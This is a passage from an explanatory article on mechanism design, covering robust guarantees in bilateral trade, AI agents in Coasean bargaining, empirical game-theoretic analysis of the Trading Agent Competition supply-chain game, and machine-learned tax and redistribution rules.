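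Carroll thinks adding parameters to the models would not be enough, because no fixed list of parameters can capture all of this. He sees no hope of finding the exact best rule in such complex problems. This is his judgement about where the field is heading, not a theorem, but results on much simpler problems support it. For example, a seller with two goods and one buyer may need to offer infinitely many lotteries over the goods, each at its own price, to earn as much as possible. Figueroa (2026) finds in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that economists have done little analysis of bargaining over several issues at once when there are payments and private information about each issue.

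The revelation principle assumes that a mechanism can collect people's full preferences. Carroll also expects this assumption to become less realistic, and he would like theorists to study how to elicit the most important information instead. Participants who can reject a decision may also need an explanation of why they can't have everything they want.

He proposes instead judging research by whether it gives designers a useful new idea, since a car buyer is better off choosing among several good cars than waiting for a perfect one. Where people use a mechanism repeatedly, as in government procurement and utility regulation, he suggests learning from past runs and adjusting the rules. The television auction shows that this attitude can work at scale, even though its designers never found the best possible rule.

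### Rules for a designer who knows less

Even the bicycle calculation relied on more than a designer would normally know. The £25 threshold is best when costs and values are both spread evenly over the same £100 range, but other distributions generally call for a different rule. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theory for assuming that everyone knows such things as one person's beliefs about another's preferences. His criticism led to what economists call the *Wilson doctrine*, the principle that a mechanism's rules should not depend on details the designer cannot know.

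Suppose costs and values really run from £60 to £160. A fixed price of £50 now produces no sales. If a coin toss decides who names the price, the average gain is still £12.50, because Ana and Raj know the market and adjust their prices to it, so the designer doesn't need to know it. But the coin toss, unlike the fixed price, isn't strategy-proof, because the best price to name depends on what the other person is likely to accept. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 proof that fixed prices, or random choices among them, are the only rules for such a sale that are strategy-proof, voluntary and exactly balanced.

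Hartline (2026) explains in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that this also limits the revelation principle. A truthful version of the coin-toss rule would ask Ana for her cost and then work out the price she would have named. Working out that price takes knowledge of the market that Ana has and the designer lacks. Hartline reports that the coin toss guarantees at least half of the best feasible gains whatever the distributions, while no rule that simply asks for types can guarantee any fixed share. A theorist who considers only truthful rules will therefore miss some of the most useful ones.

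The theory also assumes that everyone can commit to the rules. If Ana asks for £51.67 and Raj offers £48.33, there is no sale under the best rule, though both would like to try again. But if they expect a second round, each has a reason to exaggerate more in the first, and the calculation no longer holds. Designers also have trouble committing. A government that promises a supplier a fixed price, then discovers that the supplier's costs are low, will be tempted to cut the price next year. A supplier who foresees this will hide its costs.

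### Guarantees in place of the best rule

Theorists have responded by looking for rules that guarantee a share of the full gains. Liu and colleagues show that when one buyer and one seller have independent figures, the best feasible mechanism always achieves at least half of the full gains, and for some distributions it can't achieve more. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 32% and 74%. The coin toss achieves at least a quarter of the full gains, and Hartline cites an improved bound of about 37%. However, *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a proof that when the two figures are correlated, no balanced mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the gains. Ana's and Raj's figures would be correlated if both depended on the condition of the bicycle.

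Similar results exist for auctions. Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan studied a seller with two goods, whose best strategy might involve infinitely many lotteries. According to Carroll, they proved that selling each good separately earns at least half of the maximum revenue if the buyer's values for the goods are independent. Carroll defends this result to economists who find one half disappointing, calling it a decent first step when exact answers are hard and the starting point is zero.

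Other researchers bound the welfare lost to self-interested play using the *price of anarchy*, which compares welfare in equilibrium with the maximum possible welfare. If buyers bid for several goods in separate, simultaneous second-price auctions, and each extra good is worth less to a buyer the more they already have, equilibrium welfare is at least half of the maximum.

A guarantee is *informationally robust* if it holds whatever the participants know. Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris found the lowest equilibrium revenue of a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, without making assumptions about what bidders know about their own or each other's values. Revenue can't fall too far, because if winning bids were usually very low, any bidder could win at a profit by bidding a little more.

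The choice of guarantee affects the choice of rule. In an example that Hartline analyses, a seller knows only that a buyer's value is between £1 and some upper limit, say £100. To guarantee as much revenue as possible, the seller should charge £1. To guarantee a share of the buyer's value instead, the seller can draw the price at random from a suitable distribution, which earns 18% of the value on average, whatever the value is. To limit the possible loss in pounds compared with knowing the value, the seller should draw the price only from between about £37 and £100. The average loss is then never more than about £37, but the seller earns nothing from a buyer whose value is below £37. Hartline prefers to guarantee a share because a share is meaningful for both small and large sums.

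These guarantees describe the worst case. The bicycle sale achieved 84% of the full gains, where the theorem guaranteed half. If two rules guarantee half, the theorem doesn't help a designer choose between them for a particular market, but a trial in that market might.

### Cheaper bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and rights were clear, a factory and its neighbours could agree privately on how much pollution to allow. In practice they have to find one another, work out what they want, negotiate, and make sure everyone keeps to the deal. Economists call the time and money this takes *transaction costs*. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, claims that AI is causing these costs to collapse.

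*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents make new market designs feasible. Deferred acceptance would suit many labour markets, but few people could rank thousands of jobs. An agent could build the ranking from a written description and by observing the person's choices. It might work out, for instance, that a house buyer likes natural light, even though the buyer never mentioned it. Agents could also ask questions that people find awkward. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of how it will look, but if all applicants' agents ask every question the law allows, asking reveals nothing about the applicant.

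They expect this to work better for some decisions than others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. People may be unable to describe what they want, and agents may misunderstand their descriptions. Trials with real goods have begun to measure how well agents understand what people want. Reducing effort can also cause problems. When AI makes it easy to write tailored job applications, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to identify good candidates.

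Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, goes further in his personal essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines agents negotiating over problems that governments now handle with general rules. A delivery lorry's agent could pay the residents of a street for the fumes, or choose another route if that was cheaper. Ten thousand people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting more pollution. Krier still wants the state to define basic rights, enforce contracts and forbid some things outright, such as making a dangerous pathogen. He also accepts that making bargaining easier doesn't settle whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet.

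People with better agents may get a larger share of the gains. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The aim is that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But they recognise that a better agent may also bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would be left out. Krier is more optimistic, pointing out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. That comparison may fail for agents if they perform better when their owners pay for more computing power, which Shahidi and colleagues think possible.

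### What agents cannot bargain away

Ana's bicycle sale had no transaction costs. She and Raj had already found each other, they could bargain for free, and the rules made the result binding. They still lost about 16% of the possible gains, because each had private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

Honest agents could recover that loss if people were willing to use them. Suppose Raj's agent always reports his true value, and the price is halfway between the two sides' figures. If Ana's cost is £40 and her agent says so, her expected gain is £9. If she tells it to ask for £60, her expected gain rises to £12. Someone would therefore have to prevent or check such instructions. An agent can prove what the bicycle cost by showing a receipt, but it has no similar proof of how much Ana would miss it.

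Krier offers a solution to a related problem, in which homeowners hold out for huge payments from a developer. Under the proposal, the homeowners form a club, and each privately enters the least they would accept. Software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment. Krier argues that each homeowner then does best by answering honestly, because exaggerating might prevent the deal and wouldn't increase the payment.

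Whether this is true depends on how the software sets the payment. Suppose three homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000. If all three receive the same payment and nobody can receive less than their own minimum, the third homeowner's claim sets the payment at £30,000 each. If she claims £45,000 and the developer is willing to spend £150,000, the deal still goes ahead and she gains £15,000. Fixing the payment in advance at £25,000 each would remove her reason to lie, but she would refuse the deal, even though the £75,000 total is more than the £60,000 the three need. Krier would also charge persistent high bidders a fee based on the price they claim. This would discourage exaggeration, but someone would need the power to collect the fee.

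Private information also affects how much the starting position matters. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem to Coase's argument. They found that, under fairly standard assumptions about preferences and with uniformly distributed private information, even the most efficient mechanism is biased towards leaving things as they are. For instance, the bicycle stays with Ana in 44% of the cases in which Raj should have it. If the same holds for noise, a street that starts with a right to quiet will end up quieter than one that starts with a right to noise, however easily the residents' agents can negotiate.

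Some agreements fail even when no one has private information. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation reduces demand for one another's products. Each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do, so firms would break an agreement to limit automation even if negotiating it cost nothing.

Agents may make the problem worse for committees. They could rank hundreds of options on a member's behalf, but they could also search for false rankings that would get that member a better outcome. Gita had to work out how the votes would go, and her agent could do that in moments if it had a good guess at the other members' rankings.

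Agents could help more with commitment. Software can hold a payment until both sides have delivered, and two people could instruct their agents to treat a failed negotiation as final. This would make it easier to use the best feasible rule, but it wouldn't raise the 84% limit, because the theorem already assumes that everyone keeps to the rules. It also wouldn't restrain whoever controls the courts. Krier acknowledges that a government can break its own promises because no higher authority can enforce them, and hopes that public records of agents' deals would give governments more to lose by doing so.

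*A Path Towards Social Engineering* (2019) proposes using automation to make behaviour easier to predict. A mechanism could give participants a recommended algorithm, along with an argument for following it, and the designer could choose the rules that work best when participants follow it. In a first-price auction, where even experts struggle to choose a bid, the recommendation might come from market research. This wouldn't reveal anyone's private information, but it would help the designer predict how people will play under each set of rules, which is the other difficulty in comparing them. The approach works only as long as participants can't find a better strategy than the recommended algorithm, and a designer can test that by letting them search for one.

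## A simulated supply chain: searching for rules when participants adapt

In the Trading Agent Competition, research teams write programs that trade against one another in simulated markets. The competition added a supply-chain game in 2003, and within about a month most entrants had found a way of buying components that helped them individually but could ruin them all if everyone used it. The organisers changed the rules for 2004 to discourage it, but the entrants bought even more. A group at the University of Michigan then used simulations to find out whether stronger measures would have worked. The game was far too complicated to answer that question with a proof, so it was a good early test of empirical mechanism design.

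### Buying on the first day

In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues describe a game in which six programs each run a computer factory for 220 simulated days. Each program has 15 seconds to make each day's decisions. It orders processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembles them into 16 models of computer, and competes for customers' orders. Its score is its total profit, and unsold stock adds nothing to the score.

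A supplier charges half the base price for a component when all of its capacity is free, and the price climbs towards the full base price as orders use up that capacity. On day 0, the first day, all of it is free. If the parts for a computer have a combined base price of $1,000, they cost $500 on day 0, and every customer for that computer is willing to pay at least $750. So buying in bulk on day 0 looks very safe.

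Nobody knows on day 0 how many computers customers will want. If all six factories have committed money to a year's worth of parts and demand turns out to be low, they undercut one another until they all make a loss. Holding back gives a factory little protection, because its rivals' orders raise the price of the remaining capacity.

TacTex, a program from the University of Texas, requested 8,000 of each component from every supplier in its first qualifying game and went on to lead that round. Other programs began placing larger and larger orders. Nobody mentioned the tactic on the competition's message boards, possibly because the teams didn't want to draw attention to it.

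The Michigan team's program, Deep Maize, did badly against these orders, so the team changed it to block them. In the second semi-final round it asked each supplier for 85,000 of each component, or 170 days' output. Each supplier reserved capacity while it waited for an answer, so rivals later in that day's queue got useless offers. Deep Maize then accepted only a small part of the order. The organisers had foreseen this and made suppliers give lower priority to buyers who turned down offers, but the penalty only took effect after day 0, when prices were less attractive anyway.

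The blocking seems to have helped almost everyone. In the heat with Deep Maize, the programs made an average profit of $7.02 million, while those in the other heat lost an average of $17.51 million. But the heats differed in entrants and levels of demand, and across all the semi-final and final games the difference was only marginally significant.

For 2004, the organisers revised the suppliers' price formula, divided the customers into market segments and introduced a charge for storing components. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, report that day-0 orders remained very high in the qualifying round, so the organisers multiplied the storage charge by five. Even after this increase, day-0 orders in games without blocking were 14% larger than in 2003.

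The teams may not yet have adapted to the charge, in which case the organisers only had to wait. Or bulk buying may still have been the best response, in which case the organisers needed a higher charge or a different rule. The tournament couldn't settle this because it generates results from only one path of strategy combinations, as Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman point out in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*.

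### Two firms and a fee

A much smaller game, in which two firms each choose to buy Early or Late, illustrates what the organisers needed to know. The table gives the profit of the firm choosing the row, in thousands of pounds.

| | Rival buys Early | Rival buys Late |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Early | 6 | 14 |
| Buy Late | 4 | 10 |

Each firm earns more by buying Early, whatever its rival does, so both buy Early. Each then earns 6, but would earn 10 if both waited. Now suppose an organiser charges a fee for buying Early.

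| Fee | Profit each if both still buy Early | Equilibrium | Profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Both buy Early | 6 each |
| 1 | 5 | Both buy Early | 5 each |
| 3 | 3 | One buys Early, the other Late | 11 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | Each tosses a coin | 7 each on average |
| 5 | 1 | Both buy Late | 10 each |

An organiser who tested these fees on the firms' existing behaviour would see a fee of 5 cut profits from 6 to 1, and would reject fees altogether. Once the firms adapt, a fee of 5 raises profits to 10, and nobody pays it. A fee of 1 is too small to change what they do, so it only costs them money. Fixed behaviour can also make a bad rule look good. If both firms were beginners who hadn't thought of buying Early, a trial with no fee would show profits of 10 each, and the organiser would see no need for a fee.

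With a fee of 3, each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival, so there are several equilibria. In two of them, one firm buys Early and the other buys Late. In another, each firm tosses its own coin to decide. Total profit is higher than the original 12 in all of them, but the poorer firm earns only 4 in the lopsided equilibria, less than with no fee. If the organiser only wants to prevent both firms from buying Early at once, the lopsided equilibria always achieve this, but with coin tosses both firms still buy Early a quarter of the time.

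So the organiser can't score this fee without deciding which equilibrium to expect. One cautious approach is to score every rule by its worst equilibrium. Another is to average over the equilibria, weighting each by how likely it seems. With a fee of 5, Late is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the organiser doesn't have to make this decision.

### Estimating the game

Nobody could write down a table of profits for the supply-chain game, so the researchers had to estimate one, starting from a list of candidate strategies. Estelle and colleagues used two versions of Deep Maize for the 2003 game. The versions differed only in how they handled day 0, when the aggressive version ordered in bulk and the baseline version acted as it would on any other day.

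The analyst then simulates the *profiles*, or combinations of strategies. Because the six players are interchangeable and each has two strategies, there are only seven profiles, one for each possible number of aggressive players. The researchers ran at least 30 games of each.

Profits depended heavily on customer demand, which varied by chance. A game took about an hour, so running thousands of them to average out the luck was impractical. The researchers instead fitted a line relating profit to demand and used it to calculate the average profit over all the demand levels the rules could generate, weighted by how often each would occur. These adjusted averages became the payoffs of the empirical game.

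Next, the analyst looks for profiles with low regret. If $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ is player *i*'s payoff from strategy $s_i$ when the others play $s_{-i}$, and $S_i$ is the list of strategies available to *i*, the regret of a profile *s* is

$$\epsilon(s) = \max_i \left[\, \max_{s_i' \in S_i} u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \right]$$

With a fee of 1 in the two-firm game, the profile in which both buy Late has a regret of 3, because either firm could switch to Early and earn 13 instead of 10. The profile in which both buy Early has a regret of zero. Estimated payoffs are never exact, so analysts usually accept profiles with small regret.

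In the estimated 2003 game, the only equilibrium without randomising had four aggressive players and two baseline players. There was also one equilibrium in which all six players randomised in the same way. Each was aggressive with 82% probability and lost $9.59 million on average. Bulk buying therefore made sense for an individual player, even though each additional aggressive player reduced the group's total profit by about $20.9 million.

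The analyst scores the rule by the outcomes in the low-regret profiles, then looks for a strategy outside the list that would do better against the strategies in those profiles. If there is one, the analyst adds it to the list and runs the simulations again. Once the search stops finding improvements, the analyst has a score for that rule and can move on to the next.

### Would any storage charge have worked?

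Kiekintveld and colleagues applied this approach to the 2004 rules, letting the designer set the storage charge. Their six strategies were versions of Deep Maize that multiplied its standard day-0 request by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. Six players whose multipliers totaled 3 could expect to commit about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the entire game. The designer wanted the multipliers' total to stay below some limit in every equilibrium, so a charge failed if the total reached the limit in even one.

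The researchers tried annual storage charges of 0%, 50%, 100%, 150% and 200%. Six players choosing among six strategies can form 462 profiles, and the researchers covered about a tenth of them by running 2,670 games over six months. At that rate, covering all of them would have taken five years.

They therefore had to choose which profiles to simulate. For each charge, they began with ten random profiles, then repeatedly picked the profile that looked most stable so far and simulated one player switching strategy. Each simulation either revealed a profitable switch or added evidence that the profile was an equilibrium. As a check, they fitted three kinds of statistical model to the random profiles and worked out equilibria from the predicted payoffs. With every method, they found that higher charges would reduce early buying.

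They also agreed that the reduction would be too small. At the charge used in the final round, the estimated total was between about 3.0 and 4.5, or a third to a half of the suppliers' capacity. The real entrants bought slightly more than that. So most of the bulk buying was a rational response to the new rules, and waiting for the teams to adapt would not have solved the problem.

Extending the upper estimates in a straight line suggested that a 320% charge would reduce the total to 2, still more than the organisers wanted. When the researchers simulated that charge, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, barely lower than at 200%, and the players almost always lost money. In their 2006 paper on the method, Vorobeychik and colleagues concluded that no reasonable setting was likely to have had the desired effect.

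Wellman and colleagues warn that a simulator may only approximate the situation an analyst cares about, but here the researchers could run the competition's own software. Their conclusion covers only storage charges, though. Most people involved had come to see the 2003 price formula as the real flaw, and the simulations didn't test alternatives to the formula that replaced it in 2004. Every simulated player was also a version of Deep Maize, which ended the 2004 final with a large unsold stock and came fifth out of six. A program that managed its stock better might have stayed profitable with a storage charge of 320%.

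### How accurate the payoffs need to be

With a fee of 3, no profile in the two-firm game has a regret above 1. If both firms buy Early or both buy Late, one of them could gain 1 by switching. An analyst whose estimates might be wrong by 0.5 therefore can't rule out any of the four profiles as an equilibrium.

In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every estimated payoff is within ε of the truth, a true equilibrium has an estimated regret of at most 2ε, because the analyst can have underestimated its payoff by at most ε and overestimated the best alternative's by at most ε. An analyst who keeps every profile with an estimated regret of 2ε or less will therefore find all the equilibria. By similar reasoning, any other profiles kept have a true regret of at most 4ε.

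This is useful for a designer who scores rules by their worst equilibrium, since overlooking an equilibrium could make a bad rule look safe. The search in the storage study had no such guarantee. It could confirm that a profile was fairly stable against the listed alternatives, but it couldn't rule out other equilibria among the profiles it never sampled.

The guarantee takes many simulation runs. Suppose profits in the two-firm game vary over a range of 20 from run to run. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, the analyst needs 1,154 runs of each profile to be 95% sure that all eight estimated payoffs are within 1 of their true values. Getting them within 0.5 takes 4,615 runs of each profile, which at an hour per run adds up to more than two years of simulation for the four profiles.

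Areyan Viqueira and colleagues reduce the sampling needed with an algorithm that works in rounds and stops sampling a payoff once its estimate is accurate enough for finding equilibria. In tests on artificial games, the algorithm could match or beat the accuracy of sampling everything equally, with far less data. The estimates were accurate more often than the theory guarantees, so the run counts above are probably higher than necessary.

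### Choosing which rules to try

The storage study had only one number to adjust, so it could test a handful of values. When a rule has several such numbers, testing every combination soon becomes impossible. One solution is *black-box optimisation*, in which a search program uses the scores of earlier rules to choose the next one, without knowing how those scores were produced. Vorobeychik and colleagues used this method to search for fairer shared-good auctions, and applied the same framework to other two-player games.

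The two-firm game shows how a simple search can fail. Suppose both firms use the same strategy, which may be random. As the fee *f* rises from 0 to 2, each firm's profit falls from 6 to 4, because both keep buying Early and pay the fee. As the fee rises from 2 to 4, they buy Early less often, and each firm's expected profit is 3*f* − 2, which reaches 10 at a fee of 4. A program that started with no fee and tried only small increases would find that each one lowered profits, so it would never reach the fees that work.

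*Bayesian optimisation* is less likely to get stuck. The program predicts the score at every setting, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and favours settings where the predicted score is high or very uncertain. After disappointing results at 0 and 1, it might still try a fee of 5 because its prediction there is uncertain. In *Designing Mechanisms from Data* (2020), Areyan Viqueira, Cousins, Mohammad and Greenwald applied the technique to rules, using a version that allows for noise in the scores. Noise matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. They proved that their approach finds a nearly optimal rule when choosing from a finite list, but had no such proof for Bayesian optimisation.

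Evolutionary methods can help when a game has multiple equilibria. Stephen Phelps, who wrote his doctoral thesis on *Evolutionary Mechanism Design* (2007), and colleagues compared two double-auction rules by modelling how a population of traders would shift towards more successful strategies over time. In the two-firm game with a fee of 3, buying Early earns more than the alternative when fewer than half of the population does it and less when more than half does. The population therefore settles at half and half, which corresponds to the coin-tossing equilibrium. When a population can settle in several places, the designer can average across them, using the share of starting points that lead to each one as a rough weight.

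All these searches still require the analyst to estimate a new game for each rule. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) trains one neural network to predict payoffs across a range of rules. Its test case is an auction for advertising space beside search results, in which the publisher sets a minimum bid to maximize its revenue. Advertisers bid, see the provisional result and try to revise their bids. The revisions only sometimes go through, so advertisers have to choose their first bids carefully.

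The researchers compared a network that predicted a strategy's average payoff with one that also took the bidder's own type into account. Both were accurate within the range of minimum bids they had trained on, but only the network that used types stayed accurate outside it. That would be valuable to a designer, given how badly the straight line from 200% to 320% did in the storage study, but the evidence comes from a single simulated auction. The researchers also check each equilibrium found using the network with extra simulations, which would catch some of its mistakes.

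Empirical mechanism design has also been applied to network security. Gatchel and Wellman cite a study by Wang and colleagues of how well different security levels stop attacks on mixnets, which are networks that hide who is communicating with whom by passing messages through servers that shuffle them. The study estimated a separate game for each of four security levels. An attacker may change tactics when security improves, so testing each level against one fixed attack would be the same mistake as testing a fee on firms that never adapt.

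### Strategies nobody listed

Regret measures only the gain from switching to another strategy on the list. Suppose the fee of 5 applies only on the first day, so a firm that places its bulk order on the second day avoids the fee and earns 13 against a rival who buys Late. Adding this strategy to the list raises the regret of the profile in which both firms buy Late from zero to 3. Running more simulations of Early and Late would not reveal the problem.

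Leaving out a strategy can greatly change the results of an analysis, as the 2003 tournament shows. When Estelle and colleagues added blocking as a third strategy, every equilibrium they found in which no player randomised had between one and three blockers. The profile with four aggressive players and two baseline players was no longer an equilibrium. If one player was certain to block, the others could expect an average profit of $5.92 million or $7.01 million, depending on the equilibrium, instead of a loss of $9.59 million.

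The storage study left out blocking, and a program called FreeAgent won the 2004 final with a new form of it. The revised price formula had made Deep Maize's old version too expensive. Like most of its rivals, FreeAgent bought processors in bulk on day 0, but it used its requests for other parts only to block those rivals. Processors make up about half the cost of a computer's parts, so FreeAgent secured the most important savings and accepted higher prices for the rest. Three rivals had a fallback plan and placed large orders the next day, but Deep Maize had no such plan and was left with parts it couldn't assemble into computers.

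A single day-0 multiplier can't represent FreeAgent's strategy at any setting. The finding that storage charges couldn't prevent early buying probably still holds, since five of the six finalists still bought most of their processors on day 0. But the study's profit estimates could be far off in a game where an agent blocks.

A partial remedy is to have a program look for new strategies. According to Wellman and colleagues, Phelps and his co-authors did this in 2006 with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines strategies and keeps those that perform best against the current equilibrium. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind introduced *policy-space response oracles*, which use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) instead. Their method trains a strategy to beat the current equilibrium, adds it to the list, finds a new equilibrium and repeats. Other researchers have also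 used reinforcement learning to design the rules, including tax schedules.

Gatchel and Wellman found a way to construct new strategies without additional simulations. Their network predicts how well each listed strategy does for each type of bidder, so they can combine strategies by using the best one for each type. If one strategy works best for advertisers who value a click at under £1 and another works best above that, a new strategy can switch between them at £1. Some of these combinations beat the original equilibrium, so the original list had left out useful strategies that could be built from those already on it.

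If training produces a better strategy, the old equilibrium was not a true one. If it doesn't, there may be no better strategy, or the training may not have been good enough to find one. Training is also limited to the actions the simulator allows. Two teams in the supply-chain game could have emailed each other and agreed to divide up the suppliers, but training inside the game could not have found that strategy.

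Longer strategy lists also need more simulation. Six players have 28 profiles when there are three strategies and 5,005 when there are ten. Dividing a limited simulation budget unevenly among the rules being compared can bias the result. If the search for loopholes runs for a month under one rule and a day under another, the second rule may look better only because nobody has found its loopholes.

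## Tax and redistribution rules found by machine learning

The storage-charge study adjusted one number, but an income tax has a separate rate for each band of income, and a government can change all of them every year. Some researchers now leave choices like these to neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting a very large number of internal settings. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. For some auctions, theorists had already proved which designs were best, and a network called RegretNet found the same ones. Tax rules are harder to check, because theory covers only simplified economies and people disagree about what a good outcome would be.

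### A small economy with a tax planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated world called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses, which also earn coins. Workers differ in skill, so some earn more per house than others. A game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Its inputs include what workers own and trade, but not how skilled they are. Each worker gets an equal share of the revenue.

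Nobody told the workers how to behave. Each one learns by trial and error to increase its own utility,

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where *C* is the worker's coins, *L* is the labour it has done, and a positive *η* makes each extra coin worth less than the last. The most skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, and the others learned to gather materials and sell them.

The planner is also a neural network and learns from the same games. In the inner loop, workers look for the best response to the current taxes, which supplies $s_d$ in the notation used earlier for the design problem. In the outer loop, the planner searches for *d*, the taxes that give the best results once workers have responded.

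Training the planner and the workers together is unstable. If the planner raises a rate and the workers haven't yet reacted, the increase looks harmless. What workers learned under earlier taxes may also be wrong under the current ones, and a worker that faces heavy taxes before it has learned to build well may stop building altogether. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for labour first and taxes later. The planner's early taxes were close to random, so that workers learned to respond to almost any schedule. The planner then began to concentrate on the rates that worked best, while the workers kept adapting.

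### Equality times productivity

One of the two scores that the researchers had the planner maximise was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0 when one worker has everything to 1 when all have the same amount.

This sounds like an even-handed compromise, but some algebra shows that it takes a strong position. If four workers have $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3 \le x_4$ coins, the score works out as

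$$2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0\,x_4$$

Four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins score 66.7. If the richest has 50 instead, the score is still 66.7, because the fall in equality cancels the rise in productivity. Keeping the richest worker productive can still raise the score, because that worker's taxes go to the others, but the coins the worker keeps add nothing to it.

The other score divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and adds up the results. Zheng and colleagues call this "utilitarian", although an ordinary utilitarian sum weights everyone equally.

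### Comparison with the Saez formula

The main rival was a formula for the best tax rates that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The rate on the next coin for someone earning *z* is

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e}$$

Here *G*(*z*) is how much the planner values an extra coin for people earning more than *z*, compared with 1 for the average person. The quantity *α*(*z*) is large when many people earn about *z* and few earn more. A tax at *z* then discourages many people and collects little from those above. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people respond to the tax. If it is 0.5, a 10% rise in the share of each extra coin they keep raises their income by about 5%. With *G* = 0.4, *α* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the rate is 37.5%.

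In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the AI Economist produced almost the same taxes and welfare as the formula. In Gather-Trade-Build, it outperformed the formula by about 8% on weighted utilities and 12% on equality times productivity with four workers, and by 2% and 8.6% with ten.

The formula did worse because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the four-worker economy, only the most skilled worker earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket. When the planner raised that bracket's rate, that worker bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though they never paid the higher rate. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula gave its best results with a value of about 3. In the example above, that change would cut the rate from 26% to 9%.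 The researchers used the higher value, so a poor estimate doesn't explain why the formula did worse.

The skilled workers also learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 70. An analyst with a fixed list of strategies might have missed this one. But the simulated workers could not move abroad or hide income, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives as one reason for caution about the welfare ranking.

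An earlier version of the study, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), reported that the learned taxes beat the formula by 16% on equality times productivity. It also tested the taxes on people, who played in groups of four and were paid about $20 an hour. In that test, the learned taxes did about as well as the formula on equality times productivity and significantly better on weighted welfare. The players also blocked one another from reaching the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had never done.

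The human game differed from the simulated one in other ways. The researchers couldn't find a trading screen that people could use, so they removed trading, which was the main interaction that the formula leaves out. They also replaced the changing taxes with one fixed schedule. So the test showed that the learned taxes could work tolerably well with people, but not whether the advantage seen in the simulation would appear with them.

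### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, started from human behaviour and let the players judge the result. In their investment game, four people receive coins in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins a round. The other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group.

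If the others receive 2 coins each and contribute everything, while the richer player contributes 5, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

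Equal shares create a *social dilemma*, in which each party gains by holding back but all are worse off if everyone does. Each coin contributed returns only 0.4 coins to the player who gave it, and in the experiments contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, which removes the dilemma but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. Poorer players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule, but richer players did not.

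To find a better rule, the researchers collected data from thousands of people playing the game. They trained neural networks to imitate how these people contributed and voted, then trained a planner to design a rule that would win the votes of these simulated players. They tested the planner's rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. To compare it with a rival, new groups played ten rounds under each rule and then voted on which to play again. Each rule's chance of being replayed equaled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

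| Rival rule | Voters | Share preferring the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 736 | 57% |
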